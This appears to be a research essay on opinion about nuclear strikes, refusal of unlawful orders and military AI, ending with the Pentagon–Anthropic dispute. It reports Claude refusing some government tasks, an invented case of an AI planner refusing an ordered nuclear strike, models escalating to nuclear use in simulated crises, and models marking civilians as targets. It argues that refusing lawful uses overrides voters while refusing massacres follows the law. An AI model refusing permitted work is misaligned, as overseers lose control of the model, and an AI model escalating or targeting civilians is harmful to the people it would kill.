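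When Indians favoured nuclear retaliation, the share who thought it likely rose from 61 to 82 percent among American employees, 58 to 83 percent among British employees, and 64 to 77 percent among parliamentarians. All three increases were statistically significant.

This too is a decision about retaliation, so the estimates for North Korea are the closest comparison. Participants expected public opinion to have much more influence on India's leader than on their own. Smetana and colleagues relate this to a common bias, in which people regard their own side as principled and foreigners as driven by domestic politics. Participants may also have known less about Indian politics than about how their own government makes decisions, in which case they might reasonably have relied more on the one poll in the memo.

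Public opinion can affect deterrence even if a country's own leaders ignore it. If citizens strongly oppose nuclear use, enemies may doubt their government's threats and allies may doubt its protection. Public support makes the threats more believable, but it can also make an enemy doubt that restraint will keep it safe and make allies fear being dragged into a nuclear war. Officials might pay much less attention to a poll from Russia or North Korea than to one from India, which is a democracy.

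### Whether officials are more cautious than voters

Press and colleagues thought in 2013 that elites might not differ dramatically from the public in their views on nuclear weapons. Most later studies contradict this. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found American military officers and strategists significantly more reluctant than the American public to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or thought about them more, answered more like the experts. That suggests knowledge makes people cautious, although cautious people may also be more likely to read about nuclear war.

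Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, also found substantial differences between British parliamentarians and citizens. Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, found important gaps in Germany. Elites and the public can differ even when both oppose nuclear use. In the research described in Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*, the vast majority of respondents opposed nuclear use in all four scenarios, and elites were even more reluctant than the public.

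Given that background, it is surprising that 57 percent of American government employees would advise a nuclear strike on Iran. But people who work on policy are not necessarily experts on nuclear weapons, and the employees may resemble the general public more than they resemble Logan's officers. British parliamentarians were less willing than British employees to advise a strike, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If caution grows with expertise or responsibility, the people around a president during a crisis could be harder to persuade than the employees were. They could still respond to public opinion, since people who start out more reluctant than voters can change their views by just as much.

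### What senior officials did in wargames

Some of the best evidence about senior officials comes from wargames, in which they acted out a crisis and decided what to do. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) studied declassified records of American games and found that the players chose not to launch nuclear attacks. The 26 games were held between 1958 and 1972, and some involved enemies without nuclear weapons (Ludvik 2019, *Article Review 120*). The players included McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The designers of one game tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players didn't see how bombing would deter further attacks.

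When players discussed their reasons afterwards, they mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. They raised ethics in only two or three games (Ludvik's review gives both figures) and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Ordinary Americans gave different reasons in Slovic and colleagues' 2024 survey. Those who chose a ground war over bombing an Iranian city wrote mostly about precedent and the wrongness of killing innocent people.

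Ludvik reads the near-silence on ethics as evidence against a taboo among policymakers. Some may have had moral objections but thought practical ones would be more persuasive to other officials. Still, they debated nuclear use, which people who found it unthinkable would not do. Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, and notes that a game about a crisis in Poland may have given players little reason to use a nuclear weapon.

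Students at Stanford who played similar games in the 1960s were less cautious than the officials, which fits the gap in the surveys. The games are weaker evidence on whether officials listen to voters. No player had to face an angry electorate, and domestic opinion was not one of the five reasons Pauly looked for, although concern for reputation could include it. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on nuclear planning, argues that scenarios for nuclear use should include the political difficulties of crossing the nuclear threshold. Officials in the games had enough other reasons to hold back, but public opinion could give a real president another reason to do so, or a reason to strike.

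### Leaders who make the opinion they follow

Leaders help create public opinion, although the experiments treat it as existing before leaders respond to it. After the bombings of 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, presented them as a decision carefully weighed against a land invasion. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that this account still shapes what people believe, although many historians dispute it. Sagan and Valentino built their Iran survey around the same choice between a nuclear strike and a land invasion.

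Americans' views on nuclear disarmament also shift when they learn what others think. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons cite their earlier experiment, in which support for the treaty fell significantly when people read that elites and other groups opposed it. A president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon could therefore argue for a strike first and then point to the polls. The polls would then show that the public permitted the strike, but not that public opinion caused it.

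Public opinion that leaders have encouraged can also constrain them. An interviewee told Chatham House that governments in India and Pakistan describe nuclear weapons to their citizens as essential to national security, and that officials can then become locked into the positions they have promoted. A leader who later wanted to back down would face a public taught to expect firmness.

However, persuasion does not always work. Smetana and colleagues note that many of Russia's recent nuclear threats appeared only in local, Russian-language media, and suggest that the government may have wanted to build support at home for nuclear use. But Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians love their children too* reports that Russians' approval of nuclear use against NATO did not change significantly.

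## Does the public want soldiers and machines to refuse unlawful orders?

A president who orders a nuclear strike needs other people to carry it out, and armed forces now also use AI to help choose targets. Voters who would approve of the strike may still want everyone down the chain of command to refuse unlawful orders. They may believe that bombing Mashhad would be lawful, or they may trust this president but want protection against the next one. Pollsters have asked about support for a strike and support for refusing unlawful orders separately, so nobody knows how many people hold both views.

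Under the US military's legal code, service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and having followed a superior's order is no defence in court (Carpenter and Santoso, in *Just follow orders or obey the law?*). According to Just Security, the duty to refuse covers "manifestly" or "patently" illegal orders, such as an order to torture a prisoner. A soldier who refuses a lawful order can face a court martial, so refusing is risky whenever the law is unclear.

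### What Americans want soldiers to do

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had all served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". The Defense Department then announced that it was investigating one of the senators, according to *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO.

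A week after the video, YouGov (2025) asked 8,419 American adults what service members should do if the president gave them an order they believed to be illegal. Fifty-two percent said they should not follow it, 24 percent said they should, and 24 percent were not sure.

YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025), a survey of 1,108 citizens that began the same day, asked the question about four presidents by name. The table shows the percentage who said the service member should not have followed the order.

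| President giving the order | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 54 | 73 | 56 | 32 |
| Barack Obama | 54 | 65 | 56 | 41 |
| Donald Trump | 55 | 81 | 59 | 27 |
| Joe Biden | 58 | 69 | 58 | 48 |

Total support for refusal hardly changes from one president to another, but support within each party does, because many people's answers depend partly on who gives the order. The same people answered about all four presidents, so at least 21 percent of Republicans must have wanted troops to refuse Biden's order but not Trump's, and at least 12 percent of Democrats must have wanted them to refuse Trump's but not Biden's. Most Democrats still wanted troops to refuse a Democratic president, while 53 percent of Republicans wanted them to follow Trump's order.

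The question also does not specify whether the soldier is right about the law. A respondent who said "follow" might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders but doubt that a young lieutenant can recognise one. The same doubt would apply to an AI system that had to judge an order itself.

People were more divided about the lawmakers than about the principle of refusing illegal orders. *Americans are more sympathetic to Democratic lawmakers than to Trump* (David Montgomery, YouGov, 2025) reports that 46 percent approved of the lawmakers' message and 39 percent disapproved. Only 26 percent approved of Trump's response. The 39 percent is well above the 24 percent who wanted troops to follow an illegal order, which suggests that some critics objected more to the messengers, or to politicians addressing troops directly, than to refusing such orders.

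None of these polls mentioned civilians or nuclear weapons. Many respondents were probably thinking of current events, such as American strikes on Caribbean boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. Forty percent believed Trump had already issued illegal military orders, a view held by 68 percent of Democrats and 7 percent of Republicans. Someone who wanted troops to refuse those orders might feel differently about a nuclear order in a war that was killing American soldiers.

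### What troops say they would do

Carpenter and Santoso asked about a nuclear order, but they surveyed 818 active-duty troops, not the public. They ran the survey in June 2025, five months before the video. Nine percent said they would "obey any order", and 11 percent did not know or had no comment. When the troops described unlawful orders in their own words, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians, the most common example.

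Many troops still said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. The share was 69 percent among those who were asked this first and 56 percent among those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. The 13-point difference resembles the effect that an ethical question had on civilians in Carpenter and Montgomery's rerun of the Iran survey.

If four-fifths of the second group recognised the duty to refuse, as in the whole sample, then at least 36 percent of that group both recognised it and would drop the bomb. These answers may be compatible. Some people may not regard a nuclear strike as manifestly illegal, since the order would come from the president and they might assume that lawyers had approved it. Others may know that it would be illegal but expect to obey anyway, because armies train people to obey and punish those who don't.

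Another survey from the same research group in 2025, whose sample included veterans, found much less obedience. UMass Amherst reports that 44 percent would comply with an order to take part in a nuclear bombing of a city and 42 percent would refuse. Another 14 percent chose "other", and many of them wrote that they would be reluctant. Veterans no longer risk punishment for refusing, which may explain some of the difference. The surveys' estimates, which range from 44 to 69 percent, are too far apart to establish how many troops would obey such an order. Carpenter calls what they would do in practice "a murkier question", according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

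### Six uses of military AI

Public opinion about machines is harder to judge, because researchers have mostly asked how much AI should do, not what it should refuse to do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest survey. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

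Everyone rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three contribute to killing and three do not. Within each set, the researchers intended the AI to take over progressively more of the decision.

| What the AI does | Lethal? | Role of the AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | Supports decisions | High |
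| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | No | Human stays involved | High |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts on its own | High |
| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Yes | Supports decisions | Highest of the lethal uses |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | Human stays involved | Middle of the lethal uses |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts on its own | Lowest of all six in every country |

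The non-lethal uses scored higher on average than the lethal ones in every country, though the gap was smaller in China and Taiwan than in Europe. Even the autonomous weapon averaged at least 4, the middle of the scale, in every country except Britain, where it averaged 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people's unease centres on machines that kill without human oversight, and that they do not reject military AI as such.

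The ratings probably understate that unease, because the autonomous weapon in the question was a "defense system" that destroyed enemy units on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues expect people who oppose lethal autonomy on principle to object even more to an offensive weapon. A global online survey from 2015 supports this expectation. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 85 percent of respondents said that lethal autonomous weapons should not be used for offensive purposes. The 2026 question also did not mention civilians, so a rating above 4 does not mean that people would accept an AI that bombed a city.

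The ratings also do not isolate the effect of removing the human. Finding evacuation routes saves lives, unlike jamming a radio, so those two uses differ in more than who makes the decision. A cleaner test would give everyone the same description of a weapon and vary only whether an officer has to approve each attack.

### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes associated with support for all six uses combined. For each attitude, the table shows how many points higher or lower support was on the seven-point scale among people who scored one point higher on that attitude, with the other attitudes held constant.

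| Attitude | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial to society | +0.45 |
| Accepts the use of military force (hawkishness) | +0.17 |
| Has confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Sees AI as risky to society | +0.10 |
| Opposes lethal autonomy on principle | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Trusts China, Russia and the United States | −0.02 (barely distinguishable from zero) |

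People's views of military AI are therefore more closely related to their views of AI in general than to their views about killing. Country mattered much less, explaining about 5 percent of the variation in support.

The result for risk is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They suggest that people who find AI dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect enemies to use it, and that some people see AI as powerful in both good and bad ways. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, which would make several of these attitudes appear correlated. That habit could also hide some of the effect of principled opposition.

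When the researchers looked at the autonomous weapon alone, principled opposition did predict clearly lower support, although a favourable view of AI was still about four times as strong a predictor. They measured this opposition partly by asking whether people agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. People who agree do not want a machine to kill on its own initiative, but they could disagree with one another about a machine that refuses a human's order to kill, because refusing is also a decision about life and death.

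### A Russian threat run by computer

Surveys about AI in nuclear command are rare. In one published in 2021 by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, a large majority of 85 experts thought that emerging technologies such as AI made accidental nuclear escalation more likely. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested how people react when an enemy lets a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

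Their participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In one version, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In a second, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. Some participants read that Putin would order the launch himself, and others that he had switched on an AI system that would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

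In theory, automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible because the leader gives up the chance to back down. A human may lose his nerve, since a nuclear attack on NATO could lead to the destruction of Russia, but a computer would not take that into account unless somebody had programmed it to. The table compares reactions to the automated threat with reactions to the one that Putin controlled.

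| Reaction to automation | 800 Britons, September 2023 | About 1,060 Britons, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought a Russian launch more likely if NATO attacked | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Were less willing to defy the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Thought an accidental launch more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

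In the first study, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 percent of those who read about Putin's own threat. The description of the automated threat stressed that a computer and not Putin would make the final decision. The second study removed those words, and the difference in willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant. Automation made the parliamentarians less willing to defy Russia, even though it did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

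Britons in both public samples thought a machine was more likely than Putin to start a nuclear war by mistake. A famous case from September 1983 supports that view. A Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning on, whereas an automatic system might have launched a strike in response.

But the participants were judging a foreign enemy's system aimed at them. They were not asked whether Britain should automate its own weapons, and the AI in the story could not refrain from striking. Fear of such a machine is a reason to keep humans involved, but it is little evidence of whether people would want a machine that could stop a human.

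### Controlling a machine and letting it refuse

Human control keeps a machine from attacking when no human wants it to. Building the machine so that it can refuse is a separate safeguard, against a human using it to attack. A military could adopt either safeguard or both, and with both, an attack would need a human's approval and the machine's cooperation. Most survey questions are about human control, and people who say humans should stay in control may mean that the machine should do as it is told.

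Public support for soldiers who refuse unlawful orders does not show that people want machines to refuse them too. A soldier who refuses has a conscience and risks prison, which may be why people respect the choice. In the 2025 surveys, some soldiers would drop the bomb and others would not, so a commander could look for someone else if one refused. But every copy of an AI system might refuse at once, which people who fear unlawful orders could see as an advantage and those who fear losing a war could see as a serious danger.

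Research on civilian uses of AI hints that support for a military AI that refuses orders would depend on how its task is described. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), one study randomly divided 302 people between two kinds of task. Their average preference for AI was 46.9 when the task was to check compliance with moral rules and 34.5 when it was to make moral decisions. Participants were also more likely to mention AI's lack of ulterior motives when its task was to check. A military AI's refusal could fit either description. An army could call it a check on whether a strike is legal, and an opponent could say that a computer had taken a moral decision away from an officer.

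People may also care who writes the rules for refusing. That question became a public issue in 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over limits on military use. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. For AI in warfare, people on average preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. A law requiring military AI to refuse attacks on civilians would satisfy both preferences, so the result does not mean that people want AI to obey every government order.

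None of these surveys asked whether a military AI should be able to refuse an order, and no other survey that did has come to light. An experiment with two versions of one question could test it. Everyone would read the same introduction:

*Your country's army uses an AI system to plan and launch missile strikes. The system cannot launch a strike unless a senior officer has approved it. The law forbids attacks that deliberately or indiscriminately kill civilians.*

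A computer would then randomly assign each person one of two endings:

- **Obeys:** *Once an officer has approved a strike, the system always carries it out.*
- **Can refuse:** *Once an officer has approved a strike, the system carries it out unless it judges that the strike would break this law. In that case it refuses, and the officer cannot override it.*

Both groups would answer the same question: *Do you approve or disapprove of the army using this system?*

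An officer has to approve every strike in both versions, so a difference in public support would show what people think of refusal itself. If support were higher for the system that can refuse, people would want that safeguard in addition to the officer's approval. If it were lower, they would probably think human control includes the machine's obedience. Both groups read about the law, so mentioning it would not give the second version an advantage. With about 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect a difference of six points or more, but could miss a smaller one.

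The same people could also read the story about Mashhad and say whether they would approve of the strike. That would show how many of those who approve also want a machine that might refuse to carry it out. Half the respondents should read the story before answering the question about the AI and half afterwards, because thinking about the law first lowers support for bombing civilians.

A later experiment could let the officer overrule the machine. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), which discusses how to design machines that disobey for good reasons, assumes that the person giving a command can override the machine's objection. In one of its examples, a robot taxi's passenger orders an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. An override makes sense there because the passenger may have information that the taxi lacks. In a missile system, an override would turn the refusal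 into a warning, which might be more popular but would not stop an officer determined to destroy a city.

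## Would voters turn against AI that refuses indiscriminate attacks?

Since no known survey covers machines that refuse orders, anyone who predicts a public backlash against them has to argue from evidence about other things. The argument makes four claims:

1. When their own soldiers are at risk, many voters will back a strike that kills a city's civilians.
2. Leaders respond to what voters want.
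3. If an AI system refuses to help with such a strike, voters will see it as a cause of soldiers' deaths, or as a weakness that encourages enemies to attack.
4. Governments will therefore demand that developers remove the refusal, or will buy AI from developers who never put it in.

The conclusion could be true even if the argument fails, because a government may want obedient machines whatever its voters think.

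### How many voters would resent a refusal

Support for bombing a city depends heavily on the alternatives. In the Iran surveys, between 40 and 56 percent of Americans preferred the smaller nuclear strike when the only alternative was a costly ground war, and fewer did when they saw another option.

Preference is a better guide than approval here, because some of the people who would have approved of the strike had chosen the ground war. An AI that refused to bomb the city would have given them what they wanted, so they would have little reason to be angry with it. Those who preferred the strike might be angry, but the surveys did not measure whether they would punish anyone who prevented it.

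The evidence that leaders respond to voters mostly concerns the advice officials would give during a crisis. But armed forces usually choose their AI systems before a war, when no soldiers' lives depend on a strike, and through contracts that few voters hear about. Any early pressure on a developer would probably come from officials, with voters joining in only after a refusal had made the news.

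### Blaming a machine for deaths or for weakness

Voters could blame an AI system for soldiers' deaths only if they knew it had refused, and governments could keep the refusal secret. They would also have to believe that the strike would have saved the soldiers, and that the refusal had stopped it rather than delayed it. A president who wanted to bomb the city would have a strong reason to persuade them of this, but one who had doubts about the strike might be glad of the refusal, and could keep quiet about it or use it as an excuse not to strike.

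The worry about deterrence resembles the objection to British leaders who declined to say they would use nuclear weapons. If enemies know that a country's AI will not help destroy a city, they may take the country's threats less seriously. But an AI that refuses only indiscriminate attacks would still help strike missile silos, airfields and submarine bases, so the country could still threaten many important targets.

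How much deterrence suffers also depends on whether officers can plan and launch an attack without the AI. If they can, an enemy would be foolish to count on the AI's refusal. If they cannot, an enemy who knew the system's rules might move missile launchers next to apartment blocks to make it refuse. The deterrence objection is therefore serious if no one can bypass the AI, but weak if it is one of several planning tools.

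The claim that governments would demand the removal of a refusal has better support, because the US government demanded something similar in 2026.

### The Pentagon's demand and the missile question

Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop its restrictions and allow the armed forces "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance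 law had not kept up with what AI makes possible.

In early December, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* instead describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January.

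According to officials, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic during the attack and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Michael later said in a court declaration that the meeting took place on December 4 and that the department would have had to call for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic allowed missile defence in its drafts and offered to take calls about emergencies the drafts did not cover, but the public record does not settle the matter.

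Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until the afternoon of February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company provide it without limits.

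Amodei refused on February 26, though he acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that the company's selfishness was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and of placing Silicon Valley ideology above American lives. These statements are the best evidence that a government would blame a refusing AI for deaths, since both men made the accusation before they had any soldier's death from the limits to point to.

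### Two courts and two laws

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was unlawful. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no basis to believe Anthropic would do so. She held that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government. The department remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

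Judge Lin also found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The dispute was therefore mostly about a company selling AI with conditions, rather than AI that refuses by itself.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to perform its function. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives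 did not matter. They also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, although the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

A government could apply this reasoning to an AI system that refuses to attack cities. According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the department reasonably feared losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If the department deemed a strike on a city lawful and necessary, it could argue that a developer who had trained a model to refuse the strike was a supply chain risk too. The ruling did not deal with refusals to commit war crimes, so a court might disagree in such a case.

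Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about subversion and deception and did not apply to a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On November 18, the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

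Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allows, so the two sides do not seem to agree on what the limits are. Michael also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, but CNBC reported that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

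Nobody in this dispute asked Claude to help kill civilians. Anthropic's limits concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, the hypothetical question was about shooting missiles down, and the Pentagon said it wanted only lawful uses. The dispute is strong evidence that a government will press a supplier to give up its limits, but it is no evidence that voters want AI that will bomb cities. Trump and Hegseth appealed to the president's authority and the safety of the troops, and neither claimed that the public had asked for the limits to be removed. Officials wanted control of a system they relied on, which was enough reason to press Anthropic without any public demand.

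### An invented case

Suppose the United States is fighting a country without nuclear weapons, and 10,000 American soldiers have died. The air force has an AI planner that can turn an order into a list of targets, routes and timings within an hour, work that officers can do without it in two days.

The president orders a nuclear strike on a city's residential districts to force the enemy to surrender. The AI planner declines to prepare it, explains that the order targets civilians, and offers to plan strikes on the enemy's army instead. The officers start planning by hand. Over the next two days, enemy rockets kill 60 American soldiers. A newspaper learns about the refusal, and the president's spokesman blames a computer for the soldiers' deaths.

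Judging by surveys, many Americans would probably prefer the strike, especially if the president presented a ground war as the only alternative. Some officers would refuse to take part, but many troops have told researchers that they would obey such an order, so the president could probably find people willing to do the planner's work. The spokesman's accusation is realistic, given what Trump and Hegseth wrote about Anthropic.

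No one has measured how many voters would blame the planner after reading the news, and how many would blame the president or the enemy.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether people would be angry at the planner. Support for bombing an Iranian city rose with the number of American soldiers it would save, so people might well resent a refusal they connected with 60 deaths. But those 60 soldiers are already dead, and in the experiment about North Korean missiles, the deaths of American troops did not increase demands for nuclear retaliation. Anger might therefore depend on whether people thought more soldiers would die before the officers finished their work.

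A refusal would also remind people of the law. Journalists would have to explain it, and their readers would have to think about whether it is wrong to attack civilians. That question lowered support for the bombing in Carpenter and Montgomery's survey. The effect could be smaller if the president's lawyers insisted that the strike was lawful. Opinions would probably also split by party, as they did over whether troops should refuse an illegal order from Trump.

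The government's response is easier to predict. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the government could buy a planner from another company. The original developer could sue but would probably not get quick protection from a court during a war. Before the D.C. Circuit decided Anthropic's case, it declined to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

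The effect of a refusal also depends heavily on how easily officers can work around the planner. In this story, the refusal delays the attack by two days, so it saves the city only if someone uses that time to change the president's mind. If officers could not attack without the planner, the refusal would save the city, but the president could blame it for every soldier who died from then on. A refusal that protects more civilians is therefore likely to attract more blame.

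Voters have few refusals by today's AI models to react to. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises at King's College London involving three leading models. The models escalated to nuclear use without any sign of a taboo, though they rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks, and they never chose to accommodate the enemy or withdraw. In November 2026, the research company Vals found that models had few guardrails against helping with lethal targeting and that many regularly marked civilians as military targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

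### If humans keep the launch decision

A government that bought an AI that refuses indiscriminate attacks could tell voters that only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 a senior defence official confirmed that Pentagon policy keeps "a human in the loop" on every decision to use them, and said no policy to hand that decision to AI was under consideration. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they would require human involvement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

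Congress adopted a similar principle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy is general and does not list the tasks that AI may or may not perform.

These rules weaken the charge that an AI planner that refuses a strike takes the decision away from the president, because the president can still order the strike and officers can carry it out. If soldiers die while the officers prepare it, critics can fairly say that the refusal caused a delay, but not that a computer decided the outcome of the war.

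But human control of the launch does not remove the problem. The rules cover only nuclear weapons, and a conventional bombing could also kill 100,000 people, as in one version of the Iran story. The rules also don't stop AI from shaping the decision by recommending some targets and leaving out others. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, told The Washington Post that the question is how much AI will influence the human who decides. And if officers come to depend on AI so heavily that they forget how to plan an attack without it, a president who orders one will have little ability to carry it out if the AI refuses.

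### Refusing only unlawful attacks

A developer could also limit the refusal to attacks that break the law. In principle, such a system would satisfy the Pentagon's demand, because deliberately attacking civilians is never lawful. An official told Albergotti that the Pentagon "has only given out lawful orders". If that remained true and the system judged legality correctly, it would never refuse an order. Anthropic had asked for broader limits that would also exclude some uses the Pentagon considered lawful, because it thought those uses were unsafe or the law was out of date.

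The difficulty is deciding which attacks are lawful. The strike on Mashhad is an easy case, since its stated purpose is to kill civilians. A strike on a barracks in a city center is much harder to judge. Lawyers may disagree about whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, and commanders may have information about the target that the AI lacks. An AI system that refused whenever many civilians were in danger would block some lawful attacks. Soldiers could die as a result, and voters would have good reason to complain.

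A narrower rule would avoid most of those mistakes. The system could refuse only when an order targeted civilians or when the plan included no attempt to distinguish them from soldiers. But a dishonest commander could get around this rule by describing the target falsely. Truman called Hiroshima a military base, and an AI system that accepted that description might have planned the attack.

A narrow rule would also be easier to defend in public, because a developer could truthfully say its system follows a principle most voters hold. That might not be enough during a war, since many people who endorse the principle in surveys still choose to bomb the city.

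An indiscriminate attack would be unlawful even if most voters wanted it. Noncombatant immunity protects people who have no vote in the country attacking them, and it would be worthless if that country's voters could suspend it. This is a good reason for a developer to keep the refusal, but voters could still resent the system for obeying the law, and a government could punish the developer to please them.

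### The democratic objection

Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces and can choose a different one at the next election, but they did not elect Anthropic and cannot vote out its AI. Hegseth made this point when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more practical argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

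The objection is convincing when the attack is lawful. Suppose a company dislikes a war that Congress has authorised, and trains its model to refuse to plan strikes on enemy tanks. The company would be replacing the voters' foreign policy with its own. Keeping the refusal secret would be worse, because the armed forces would discover it in the middle of a battle.

The objection that a refusal overrules voters is much weaker when the attack is unlawful. An election gives a president the authority to issue only lawful orders. American soldiers already have a duty to refuse an order to murder prisoners, and a lieutenant who refuses has not overruled the electorate. Elected politicians also made the rules that the lieutenant follows. The Senate approved the Geneva Conventions, and Congress made grave breaches of them a federal crime in 1996. An AI that refuses to help massacre a city's residents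 is following the same law.

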